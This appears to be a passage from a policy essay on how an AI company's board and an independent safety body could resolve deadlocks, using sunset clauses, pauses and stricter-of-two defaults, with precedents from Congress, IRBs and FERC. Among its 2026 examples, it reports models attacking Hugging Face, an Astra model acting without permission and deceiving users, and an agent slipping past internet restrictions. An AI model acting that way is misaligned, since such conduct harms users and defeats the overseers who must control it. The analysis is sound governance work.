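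Dziuda and Loeper found that, under fairly mild technical conditions, both parties together do better if every agreement expires automatically and the same fixed policy returns as the default, whatever they last agreed. In the example, if the loose rule expires after a year and the strict one returns, the safety body can accept the loose rule for now because it keeps its veto for next year. Its average total rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the board's from 1.5 to 4.5.

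The end date has to restore the right policy. If the loose rule returned every year instead of the strict one, the board would average 5 but the safety body would average −1, because the safety body could never get the strict rule when the evidence was troubling. Their combined total would be 4, compared with 6 when the strict rule returns. The two bodies would therefore also have to agree on which policy the end date restores, and they would prefer different ones.

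The end date has to be as credible as any other default, or the safety body will bargain as if the loose rule were permanent. Dziuda and Loeper also considered making change easier by requiring less agreement. But with two approving bodies, that would mean letting one decide alone, which the joint approval rule exists to prevent.

An end date is easiest to use when the bodies have a tested policy to return to. For example, they could loosen an existing security rule for six months and let the original return unless both agreed to keep the change. Even then, they would need to check that drift had not made the original too weak. For the new model in the running example, the old policy has no rule to return to. If the bodies adopted temporary rules for it, they would also have to specify what happens when those rules expire, or the company would again argue over whether the old policy permits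 the model.

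## Pausing until there is agreement

Under a pause default, the new model is not permitted until the board and the safety body agree, so employees don't have to work out whether an incomplete old policy permits it. The drawback is that either body can keep the work stopped by refusing to agree. How much harm that does depends mostly on which work the pause covers.

### What a pause can cover

A company can stop training a model, using it internally, releasing it, or serving it to existing customers. Each pause guards against a different danger and interrupts different useful work.

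| Activity | Danger that a pause reduces | Useful work that a pause may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model becomes more capable, or breaks out of its test environment | Training that corrects dangerous behavior |
| Internal use | The model misuses its access to company systems, or speeds up work on a riskier successor | Safety tests and searches for security flaws |
| New releases | Customers use the model to cause harm | Ordinary use, including by people who defend networks |
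| Models already in use | Harmful use continues | Services that customers depend on |

In the running example, the safety body is content for staff and outside testers to work with the model inside the company. A pause on release alone would give it nearly everything it wants. That default would be at about 8 on the scale from 0 to 10, which is the safety body's ideal, so it would have no reason to accept anything looser. A complete pause, at 10, would also stop the outside tests, so a board that drafts the rule could get the safety body to accept a 6.

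A pause on training has to specify which stage it covers. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. A pause could cover one stage or both, and could stop runs already under way or only new ones.

A pause is riskiest when it covers models already in use. If those models were switched off automatically whenever an amendment failed, either body could cut off the company's revenue by withholding consent to an unrelated rule. A drafter who wants the power to withdraw a model could instead tie it to evidence about that model.

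### Safety work during a pause

A pause can raise risk if it stops safety research or security fixes. Suppose the company's engineers are using the new model to find flaws in the servers that store its weights. If the pause covers all internal use, they have to go back to slower tools, while attackers keep whatever tools they have. A pause on training could also prevent the company from training a corrected version of a model already on sale that turns out to give dangerous answers.

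OpenAI ran into a version of this problem after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when its response apparently interrupted some of the research it needed to make its models safer. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked the other jobs one at a time. In mid-August it was still moving jobs to more secure environments, giving priority to work on safety and alignment (making models behave as people intend).

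Such interruptions may become more harmful. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models". If that happens, a pause on internal use would remove some of the company's own defenses.

Exempting safety work from a pause would help, as US government shutdowns exempt employees who protect life and property. But safety research and product development often use the same methods. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and deceived users more than its predecessor did. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to do more RL training on the same base model and use it for later products. That training could both correct the deception and produce a more capable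 model to sell. If a pause exempted "safety research", a manager could label the whole project that way.

The exemption would therefore need a list of permitted jobs, and someone outside the team that runs them would have to approve additions. The company could also require staff to do exempt work in isolated environments, so that a mistake about which jobs are safe does less damage.

### When a pause is worth its cost

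Whether pausing beats continuing depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the monthly chance of serious harm if the work continues.
- *r* is the monthly chance of serious harm caused by the pause, for example through a security flaw that nobody could fix.
- *L* is the loss if serious harm occurs.
- *c* is the monthly cost of the pause, including lost sales and the benefits that customers go without.

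The average monthly loss is *p* × *L* if the work continues, and *r* × *L* plus the cost *c* if it stops. Pausing is therefore better if (*p* − *r*) × *L* is greater than *c*.

Suppose, using invented values, that *r* is 0.05 percent, *L* is $100 billion and *c* is $300 million. If *p* is 0.2 percent, a pause avoids an average loss of $150 million a month, which is less than it costs. If *p* is 0.5 percent, it avoids $450 million a month and is worth having. The two options are equally good when *p* is 0.35 percent.

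Whether the company should pause can depend on which work is exempt. If the pause also stops security fixes, raising *r* to 0.25 percent, it avoids only $250 million even when *p* is 0.5 percent. The company should then continue, although a pause that allowed security fixes would have been worthwhile.

The board and the safety body could agree on every other number and still deadlock because one puts the monthly chance *p* at 0.2 percent (1 in 500) and the other at 0.5 percent (1 in 200). No test of a new model can measure such small chances reliably, and there is little history of similar disasters to learn from. The bodies can at least use the calculation to identify which estimate they disagree about.

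The board and the safety body may also count different losses. Most victims of an attack with the model would be outsiders, so the company might bear only $10 billion of the $100 billion. A board that considered only the company's losses would want a pause only if *p* exceeded 3.05 percent. Leaving the default to the board's commercial judgment would therefore produce too few pauses, even if the board estimated the danger accurately.

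A pause may only postpone the danger, which further complicates the test. If the company restarts the same model with the same safeguards after a month, it faces the same monthly risk as before. The pause removes a month of risk only if it shortens the model's total time in use, perhaps because a successor will replace it on a fixed date. Otherwise, the pause helps only if the company uses the time to improve its safeguards or to learn something that changes its decision.

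### Waiting for information

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) explained why learning can justify delay in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if preserved. If people preserve it now, they can still develop it later, but if they develop it and regret it, they cannot undo the development. Developing now therefore gives up the chance to act on what people learn later. Arrow and Fisher showed that this is a reason to delay even for a decision maker who is not averse to risk.

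Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision, because the company cannot recall the copies. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the model is safe and publishing it brings a $1 billion benefit, and a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous and publishing it causes a $3 billion loss. Publishing immediately is worth $200 million on average, so it looks like a good decision.

Now suppose a month of outside testing would reveal which kind of model it is, and the delay costs $300 million. If the company waits and publishes the model only if it is safe, the average result is $500 million. That is $300 million better than publishing immediately, even though publishing immediately also had a positive value.

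The argument for waiting holds only if releasing the model could do irreversible harm and testing would produce useful information. If the company could withdraw the model after a month with no harm done, it could publish immediately and learn from experience. If testing would reveal nothing, the delay would cost $300 million without any benefit. Stopping outside testers during a pause would delay the information that justifies waiting, which is another reason to let them continue.

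Information can also arrive too slowly or be too ambiguous to settle a disagreement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes this problem in assessing biological weapons risk. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models are also available by the time such studies finish.

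A pause may itself have irreversible effects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), opposes stopping or pausing AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. If a rival gained a lasting lead during a pause, the company could not undo that by restarting work. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning then applies to pausing as well as to proceeding, and the board and the safety body have to compare the two possible losses. The reasoning supports a short pause with a scheduled test more strongly than an open-ended pause in which nobody is collecting new evidence.

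### Anthropic's promise to pause

A default of pausing affects how the two bodies bargain only if both expect the company to pause even when doing so becomes expensive. The history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is useful evidence here, although the policy promised to pause over missing safeguards rather than a disagreement between two bodies.

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection, as quoted by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI.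 Anthropic left the safeguards for the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them as it learned more.

The promise always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version had a broader exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would press the US government to regulate the danger.

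Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic explained that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and that the US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that it could meet the requirements for higher levels on its own. It cited the example of securing its systems against the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND considers "currently not possible".

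Its main argument was that the danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic stopped and the others continued, Anthropic would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and less careful companies would set the pace.

To apply the cost test to this argument, suppose *p* is 0.5 percent, but in half of the cases the attacker would have succeeded with a rival's model anyway. One company's pause then prevents only half of the harm. The average loss it avoids, after subtracting *r*, is $200 million, which is less than the $300 million cost. If the rivals pause too, attackers have no substitute, and the average loss avoided returns to $450 million.

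Every developer can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, nobody pauses, even where a joint pause would benefit everyone. In June 2026, Scientific American reported, Anthropic proposed "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modeled on nuclear arms-control treaties. The company said the leading labs would have to take part for a pause to hold.

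Anthropic kept a narrower set of commitments. It promised to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund consider it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even these commitments.

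The two researchers at first reacted badly to the change. They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. An actual pause would also have been a believable warning because it would have been costly. Admitting high risk in a report that justifies a release would not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

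Williams and Freund came to a more positive view partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it had left the promise in place and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Anthropic said the old rules discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund concluded that it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't follow.

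Other critics did not accept that the exception had always made the promise weak. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding and never corrected them. They also argue that Anthropic's own reasoning requires it to push harder for regulation, since only governments can make competitors pause too. They suggest stronger commitments Anthropic could have made alone, such as requiring board approval to release any model above a certain capability level.

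Both sides of this dispute consider a written pause weak if the company bound by it can also rewrite it. Under a joint approval rule, a board could not remove the pause clause without the safety body's consent, but it would still have the incentive Anthropic described to deny that a model has reached the level where the clause applies. The safety body would therefore also need a say in deciding whether a model has reached that level.

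### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, OpenAI stopped some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested on August 7 that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of its cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused again in September. The scope and length varied by activity.

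| Work that OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| RL training on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned frontier RL run | Still on hold on August 18 |
| Astra jobs that did not meet new security standards | As OpenAI secured each job |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, in September | On October 1, for training |

During the two-week stop in August, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. While the largest run was on hold, it carried out smaller training runs and tests to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The pause therefore didn't stop all training, and some of the smaller runs produced the evidence that OpenAI wanted before restarting.

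The September pause came after an agent (a model that acts on its own) got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reported that training resumed on October 1 without internet access, which would make the pause less than two weeks long. OpenAI had said much less about resuming training than about pausing it. Two months later, according to Infocom, the news site TechCrunch was still asking OpenAI whether training was paused.

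OpenAI's management chose these pauses, so the pauses don't show how a company behaves in a deadlock. The August announcement attributes the decisions to OpenAI and does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites the halt that the *Preparedness Framework* required at the Critical level, but OpenAI's leadership decided when Astra had reached that level and which safeguards would allow work to resume.

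A pause caused by deadlock would probably be harder to end. OpenAI's managers stopped work to complete particular tasks and could restart once they were satisfied. In a deadlock, there may be no list of tasks that would end the dispute, and both the board and the safety body have to be satisfied. The OpenAI episodes are better evidence on whether a pause is feasible. They suggest that a large developer can stop selected training for a week or two and continue to operate, though OpenAI reported substantial costs and delays to its research.

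### A veto for each reviewer

On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that would make stopping a routine part of training. The guidelines call for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. OpenAI describes them as initial and hopes the documentation will eventually become as rigorous as the safety cases used in other dangerous industries, a goal it calls aspirational.

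The procedure has three steps, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

1. The training team explains how it will limit misbehavior through alignment training, isolation and monitoring.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
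3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

Each reviewer can therefore veto the run, and a veto stops it by default, even if a majority is in favor. This gives the head of safety real power in a disagreement with the head of research, who cannot start the run by outvoting or outlasting the head of safety.

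The outcome is less certain if a reviewer never answers. As with OpenAI's safety committee, it depends on whether the work needs each reviewer's approval or can go ahead as long as no reviewer objects.

The guidelines do require a training run to pause automatically if the monitoring system issues a priority alert and nobody acknowledges it within a set time. Under OpenAI's earlier August procedure, the system paged the safety, security and research teams when monitors detected a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were supposed to pause the activity themselves.

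A company needs both rules. The August rule covers what staff should do when they are unsure, but it works only if somebody reads the message and acts on it. The automatic pause works even when everyone is asleep, but it could fail if a tired employee acknowledges the alert and does nothing else. The August rule would then be the only protection left.

The guidelines also require a plan to immediately pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate their safety case. This would prevent a team from relying on an approval whose evidence no longer holds. A board and a safety body could add the same condition to their agreements.

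These vetoes still belong to managers. All the reviewers named in the guidelines work for OpenAI, whose chief executive can overrule or replace them in ways he could not with an independent safety body. The Safety and Security Committee gets access to the safety cases, but the guidelines do not list it among the reviewers with a veto. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. By November, OpenAI said safety cases and related requirements were slowing its releases.

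### The proposals of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei and OpenAI separately proposed industry-wide rules that would require developers to meet safety conditions before making more capable models. Both proposals addressed the problem that a company may fall behind if it pauses alone.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that society should limit how far the intelligence of AI systems can exceed that of people, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the requirements for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can detect what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

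OpenAI cited its September pause as a reason for shared standards. It had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs were following comparable rules. Under its second principle, every developer that reached a threshold would stop by default and would have to show that it was ready before continuing.

The proposal does not specify who would judge the demonstration. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will require some judgment, and Infocom notes that the proposal does not settle how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would have. If each company judged its own safeguards, a threshold would not resolve a dispute between its board and its safety body. If an outside authority had to approve the safeguards, the company would have to wait even when the two agreed.

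The thresholds could also cause disputes. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Infocom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores to encourage a shared measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A developer that wanted to avoid a pause might therefore dispute the measurement before discussing the safeguards.

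Amodei's essay proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace AI development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Like OpenAI's, this default is a pause triggered by a threshold, but Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

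Amodei's speed limit, by contrast, ends without anyone's agreement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and might lengthen the delay over time. A fixed wait gives a safety body time to examine a model, but it cannot by itself force a board to act on the findings.

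Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind, though other news may have contributed to the rise.

Among the critics, US Representative Greg Casar argued for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, and said he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to impose one. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported many of the proposals but doubted Amodei's assurance about stopping. Amodei had written that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi found no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time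 that he was wrong, or to stop once he had noticed.

Zvi also wanted Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant developer and country took part. The answer would separate two objections that Amodei's essay combines. If he would, his main objection is the danger of stopping alone, which enforceable agreements could address. If not, he must think the benefits of continuing outweigh the risks even without competition.

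Whether Anthropic extends its six-week delay similarly depends on the company's own judgment. Amodei said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

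## Applying the stricter of two proposals

Under a stricter-of-two default, each body submits a full proposal, and if they cannot agree, the company follows the more restrictive one until they do. In the running example, that is the safety body's proposal, so the outside testers can start work and the sales team has to wait. A complete pause would stop even the work that both bodies would allow, such as these tests.

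### How the rule shifts power

On the strictness scale, the board's ideal is 3 and the safety body's is 8. The safety body has no reason to compromise, because it can propose 8, refuse everything else, and get 8 by default over any lower board proposal. A pause default leads to a rule of 6 if the board drafts the agreement and 8 if the safety body does. If both bodies propose their ideals, the stricter-of-two default leads to 8 whichever body drafts the agreement.

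The board may therefore dislike this default more than a pause, even though a pause is stricter. While a deadlock lasts, a rule of 8 suits the board better than a rule of 10. But the board loses its main bargaining tool, the safety body's wish to avoid a complete pause.

Formally, the rule treats the two bodies alike. Either can tighten the policy alone, and neither can loosen it without the other's consent. If a lawsuit alarmed the board and it proposed 9, then 9 would apply. In practice, the safety body will usually be the stricter of the two, so the rule will mostly let it tighten the policy alone and require the board to get its consent to loosen it.

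Supporters favor applying the stricter proposal because a company can usually lift an unnecessary restriction but cannot undo an attack. The rule also lets the safety body respond to new evidence without negotiating. If drift has weakened the old policy's protection from 5 to 4, the safety body can restore it to 5 without the board's consent.

The asymmetry also makes promises harder to withdraw. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, defended removing its promise to pause. In the comments on the web forum LessWrong, one reader objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another wrote that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims but had seen few specifics. A stricter-of-two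 default would have let a safety body keep the promise in force by proposing it again.

### The ratchet objection

Opponents call the rule a one-way ratchet because either body can tighten the policy alone, but both must agree to loosen it. Karnofsky was writing about a company's public promises, but his case against rules that are hard to loosen applies here too. AI changes quickly, so a commitment that seemed right at first can later require the wrong thing. He wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons" but objects to making every change hard.

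Karnofsky's example is the protection against state-backed thieves that Anthropic's old policy seemed to require for its most capable future models. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models needing this protection would arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it that fast without pausing development, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He felt pressure to deny that models had reached the threshold, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result.

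A stricter-of-two default could put similar pressure on the employees who brief the safety body. If one alarming test result can lead to a restriction that the board cannot lift, managers have a reason to postpone the test or play down the result.

The ratchet is weaker than it looks, however, if the safety body follows the evidence. In the two-year example based on Dziuda and Loeper's work, the safety body refused to loosen a rule, even though both bodies wanted it looser at the time, because it expected the board to block any return to the strict version. Under a stricter-of-two default, the safety body could restore the strict rule by itself, so it could agree to loosen the rule without that risk. Both bodies would gain as much as they do when every loosening expires automatically.

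The objection is more serious if the safety body rarely changes its mind. Its members might expect to be blamed for an accident that followed a loosening, but very little for benefits that customers never received because of a restriction. The board could not overrule them, and could replace them only if it had that power. If it could replace them at will, the ratchet would not be much of a problem for it.

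### When neither proposal is stricter

The example has so far treated strictness as a single number, but a policy with several parts may not have one. Suppose the bodies disagree about both monitoring how customers use the model and security against theft, and they score each from 0 to 10.

| | Monitoring | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Board's proposal | 9 | 4 |
| Safety body's proposal | 6 | 8 |
| Higher score on each item | 9 | 8 |

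One proposal is clearly stricter overall only if it is at least as strict on every item and stricter on at least one. Neither proposal meets that test, because the board's is stricter on monitoring and the safety body's is stricter on security. A clause that applies "the stricter proposal" would therefore not settle which one the company must follow.

Adding up the scores shifts the dispute to how much each item should count. If security and monitoring count equally, the safety body's proposal is stricter by 14 points to 13. If monitoring counts double, the board's is stricter by 22 to 20. The ranking reverses when monitoring counts more than one and a third times as much as security.

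The more items the proposals cover, the less likely it is that one is stricter on all of them. If each body is equally likely to be stricter on any item, independently of the other items, the chance that one body is stricter on all *n* items is 2 × (1/2)^*n*. That is one half for two items and 1 in 512 for ten. A real safety body would probably be stricter on most items, so the true chance would be higher, but a single exception would still leave neither proposal stricter on every item.

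For some items, there is no agreement on which proposal is stricter. If the company keeps records of customers' conversations for a year, investigators can trace an attack more easily, but if it deletes them after a week, thieves have less to steal.

### Three ways to repair the comparison

The simplest fix is to compare the proposals item by item and take the higher score each time. This avoids having to weight the items, but it produces scores of 9 and 8, a combination that neither body proposed and that may be unaffordable. If each point costs $10 million, the board's proposal costs $130 million and the safety body's $140 million, but the combination costs $170 million. Its parts may also conflict. The board's monitoring plan might need hundreds of analysts to search customers' conversations, while the safety body's security plan limits access to those conversations to a dozen people.

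Item-by-item comparison also discourages concessions. The board may have offered 9 on monitoring only to make up for its 4 on security. If the company adopts the 9 but rejects the 4, the board has no reason to offer a 9 next time. It could propose 6 or less, and the result would be 6 on monitoring and 8 on security.

A second fix is to have a referee decide which proposal is stricter as a whole. The company then gets a policy that one body designed to work as a whole. The referee's job is narrower than that of an arbitrator, who would choose the better proposal. But the referee still has a lot of power, because the winner depends on how much weight the referee gives to monitoring. Either body could also pad its proposal to win. A board, for example, could add a strict limit on something it never intended to do, so that its proposal looked stricter overall while its security rules stayed weak.

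The board and the safety body could instead agree on a list of measurable items before any dispute. For each item, they would specify a unit and whether a higher or lower number is stricter. For example, more days of outside testing would be stricter, as would fewer employees who can copy the weights. In a deadlock, the company would apply the stricter proposed figure for each listed item and leave the rest of the policy unchanged.

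Using the list still means comparing the proposals item by item, so the combined figures could be expensive. But the bodies would decide which direction counts as stricter for each item before they knew who would gain from it, and they could leave out items that conflict. That makes the list more reliable than the other fixes for anything the company can count.

A list cannot cover kinds of rules that nobody foresaw, which is a serious gap when the model is new. It could also draw effort toward whatever it measures. Karnofsky describes something like this at Anthropic, where the goal of reaching the company's ASL-3 security standard led to a large focus on a handful of measures. The main one limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, which makes weights slower to steal. He thinks this choice was reasonable but worries that it led Anthropic to neglect many small, general security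 improvements.

### How Congress used the lower figure

The US Congress has used this approach to fund programs when its annual spending bills were late. It passes temporary laws called continuing resolutions, some of which have limited each activity to the lowest of several amounts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025), the first resolution for fiscal year 1999 used the lowest of the amounts in the House's bill, the Senate's bill, the President's request and the previous year's funding. Congress regularly used similar formulas in the 1980s.

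The closest match to a stricter-of-two default is a 2004 clause that covered a single program. In it, Congress limited funding for the Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of medical supplies, to the lower of the amounts in a House bill and a Senate committee's bill. Congress did not include the previous year's level in the comparison.

The resolution for fiscal year 2006, printed in the Congressional Record (2005), avoided the problem of undefined strictness by using the fixed-list repair with only one item on the list, the amount of funding. Each activity continued at the current rate, the House's figure or the Senate's, "whichever is lowest". The conditions on how agencies could use the money came from the previous year's laws, so nobody had to decide which chamber's conditions were stricter.

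Congress also wrote a rule that when only the House had passed a bill, the House's figure applied if it was lower than the current rate. For the Community Services Block Grant, which supports local agencies that help people in poverty, the Congressional Research Service (2005) reported that the House had voted $320 million, compared with $636.8 million the year before. By passing the resolution, the Senate let the House's figure take effect before it had passed a figure of its own.

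In a debate in the Congressional Record (2005), Senator Tom Harkin explained why a temporary formula could do lasting harm. Most education money would not go out until the following year, so a low figure for two or three months would make little difference. But the block grant paid out every quarter, so its recipients would lose half their money the next day. Harkin read a newspaper report that the director of Utah's largest community action program had already laid off six workers.

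The low figure also triggered a rule in a different law, which cut the minimum share for small states from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent if the grant's total fell below $345 million. Harkin said 13 states would therefore lose about 75 percent of their money. He had not known this when he spoke about the cut the night before. A company that combined figures from two proposals could similarly trigger changes in parts of its policy that neither body had reread.

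Harkin proposed keeping the grant at the previous year's level. The Women's Congressional Policy Institute reported that when he tried again in November, the Senate rejected his amendment by 50 votes to 46 and extended the formula to December 17. Once a low figure was in force, its supporters could keep it by blocking any change.

The precedent shows that two bodies can use such a formula repeatedly if they compare amounts of money. It is less helpful for safety rules, partly because they are difficult to measure. Also, taking the stricter rule on every item usually costs the company more, whereas the government can afford to take the lower figure for every program because that always costs it less.

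The formula also didn't apply to new activities, since the same resolution barred agencies from using the money to start any project that had no funding the year before. In effect, Congress applied the lower figure to existing work and paused new work. A company with a new kind of model is in the same position as an agency with a new project.

More recently, Congress has tended to keep the old terms. The resolution that ended the 2025 shutdown let most programs continue at the rates and conditions set by the previous year's law, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

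### Exaggerated proposals

In the one-item example, the safety body has no reason to exaggerate under a stricter-of-two default, because if it proposes 9 when it wants 8, it gets 9. Under a pause default, by contrast, a safety body can gain by pretending to be stricter than it is.

A body can gain by exaggerating how strict a policy it wants when the two bodies have something else to trade. Suppose the safety body also wants a larger testing budget, which the board controls. It can propose a strictness of 10 and offer to come down to 8 once the board provides the money.

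The board can also exaggerate, by asking for a stricter rule than it wants. Suppose it proposes 10, a complete pause, which is the rule it likes least. Its proposal is now the stricter one, so the default becomes 10. The board then offers 6. Both 6 and 10 are 2 points from the safety body's ideal of 8, so in the bargaining model the safety body accepts, and the outcome moves from 8 to 6.

This tactic works only if the board cannot withdraw its proposal. If each body may withdraw at any time, the safety body can refuse 6 and wait for the pause to become too expensive for the board. Once the board withdraws, the default returns to 8. A drafter can therefore discourage the tactic by allowing withdrawals.

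The default could also be limited to proposals that include a cost estimate and a workable plan. Karnofsky's experience supports this condition. He argues that a target pushes a company to act when it is "ambitious but achievable". One such target at Anthropic was to resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) for a few dangerous uses. This took work from many teams, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy. He thinks protection from state-backed thieves was not close to achievable. If a safety body could require that protection before release, the stricter-of-two default would become a pause with no foreseeable end.

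Somebody would have to judge whether a proposal is workable, and the company's managers know the most about what it would cost. If they alone make the estimates, they can exclude a proposal by overstating its cost, so the safety body needs its own engineers or an outside reviewer to check the figures. A proposal should count as workable if the company can carry it out, even if doing so would delay a sale. Otherwise, the board could reject almost any restriction because of the delay.

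Congress once limited how far the lower of two spending proposals could cut activities, instead of limiting the proposals themselves. A resolution that the Senate passed in November 1995 set spending at the lower of the House and Senate figures, up to the current rate (Congressional Record, 1995). If this would greatly reduce an activity in the President's budget request, the activity could continue at up to 75 percent of its current rate. Agencies could also spend more if they would otherwise have to put employees on unpaid leave.

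A safety policy could protect some work with a list of exempt tasks, like the one for a pause. The 75 percent figure would be harder to copy, because a new model has no current rate from which to calculate it.

### Research that needs two approvals

US rules for research on human subjects contain a simpler version of the asymmetry. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB), must approve a study before it begins. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, officials of the university or hospital may then disapprove the study, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". The eCFR's *Review by institution* gives a parallel rule, in nearly the same words, for research that the Food and Drug Administration regulates.

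This arrangement makes it clear which answer is stricter, because each body says yes or no to the same study and no is always stricter. For yes-or-no decisions, applying the stricter answer gives the same result as requiring both bodies' approval and pausing without it. The wording also covers an IRB that never answers, since the study still has no approval.

An AI company could adopt the rule almost unchanged for decisions about individual models under an existing policy. Managers could hold back a model that the safety body had cleared, but could not release one it had not cleared. They would gain little by exaggerating, because a decision to release or hold back a model involves no number they could inflate.

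The rule works less well for writing a policy than for approving a study. A university that doesn't run a study can continue its other research under the same ethics rules, and the researcher can revise the plan and resubmit it. But in the running example, if the board and the safety body reject each other's drafts, the company has no policy to apply. The outside testers would then have to stop, even though both drafts would have let them work.

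## Deadlines, interim rules and outside deciders

A university cannot start a study on human subjects if its ethics committee never answers. Some regulators follow the opposite rule, under which an application is approved if they don't answer it by a deadline. This rule guarantees that a deadlock will end, but in the applicant's favor.

### When a tied vote approves

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity prices in the United States. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a utility can change its rates on 60 days' notice. FERC can reject a change that is not "just and reasonable", but if it issues no order within 60 days, the change takes effect. FERC has five seats but a quorum of three, so it can vote with four commissioners and split evenly.

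They did so in 2021 over a rule from PJM Interconnection, which manages the grid for about 50 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners sell commitments to supply power in the future. In December 2019, FERC had voted two to one to make PJM apply minimum prices to bids from plants with state subsidies. PJM came to think this made some consumers pay twice, once for the subsidized plant and again for the plant that won the auction instead. On July 30, 2021, it filed a much narrower minimum-price rule.

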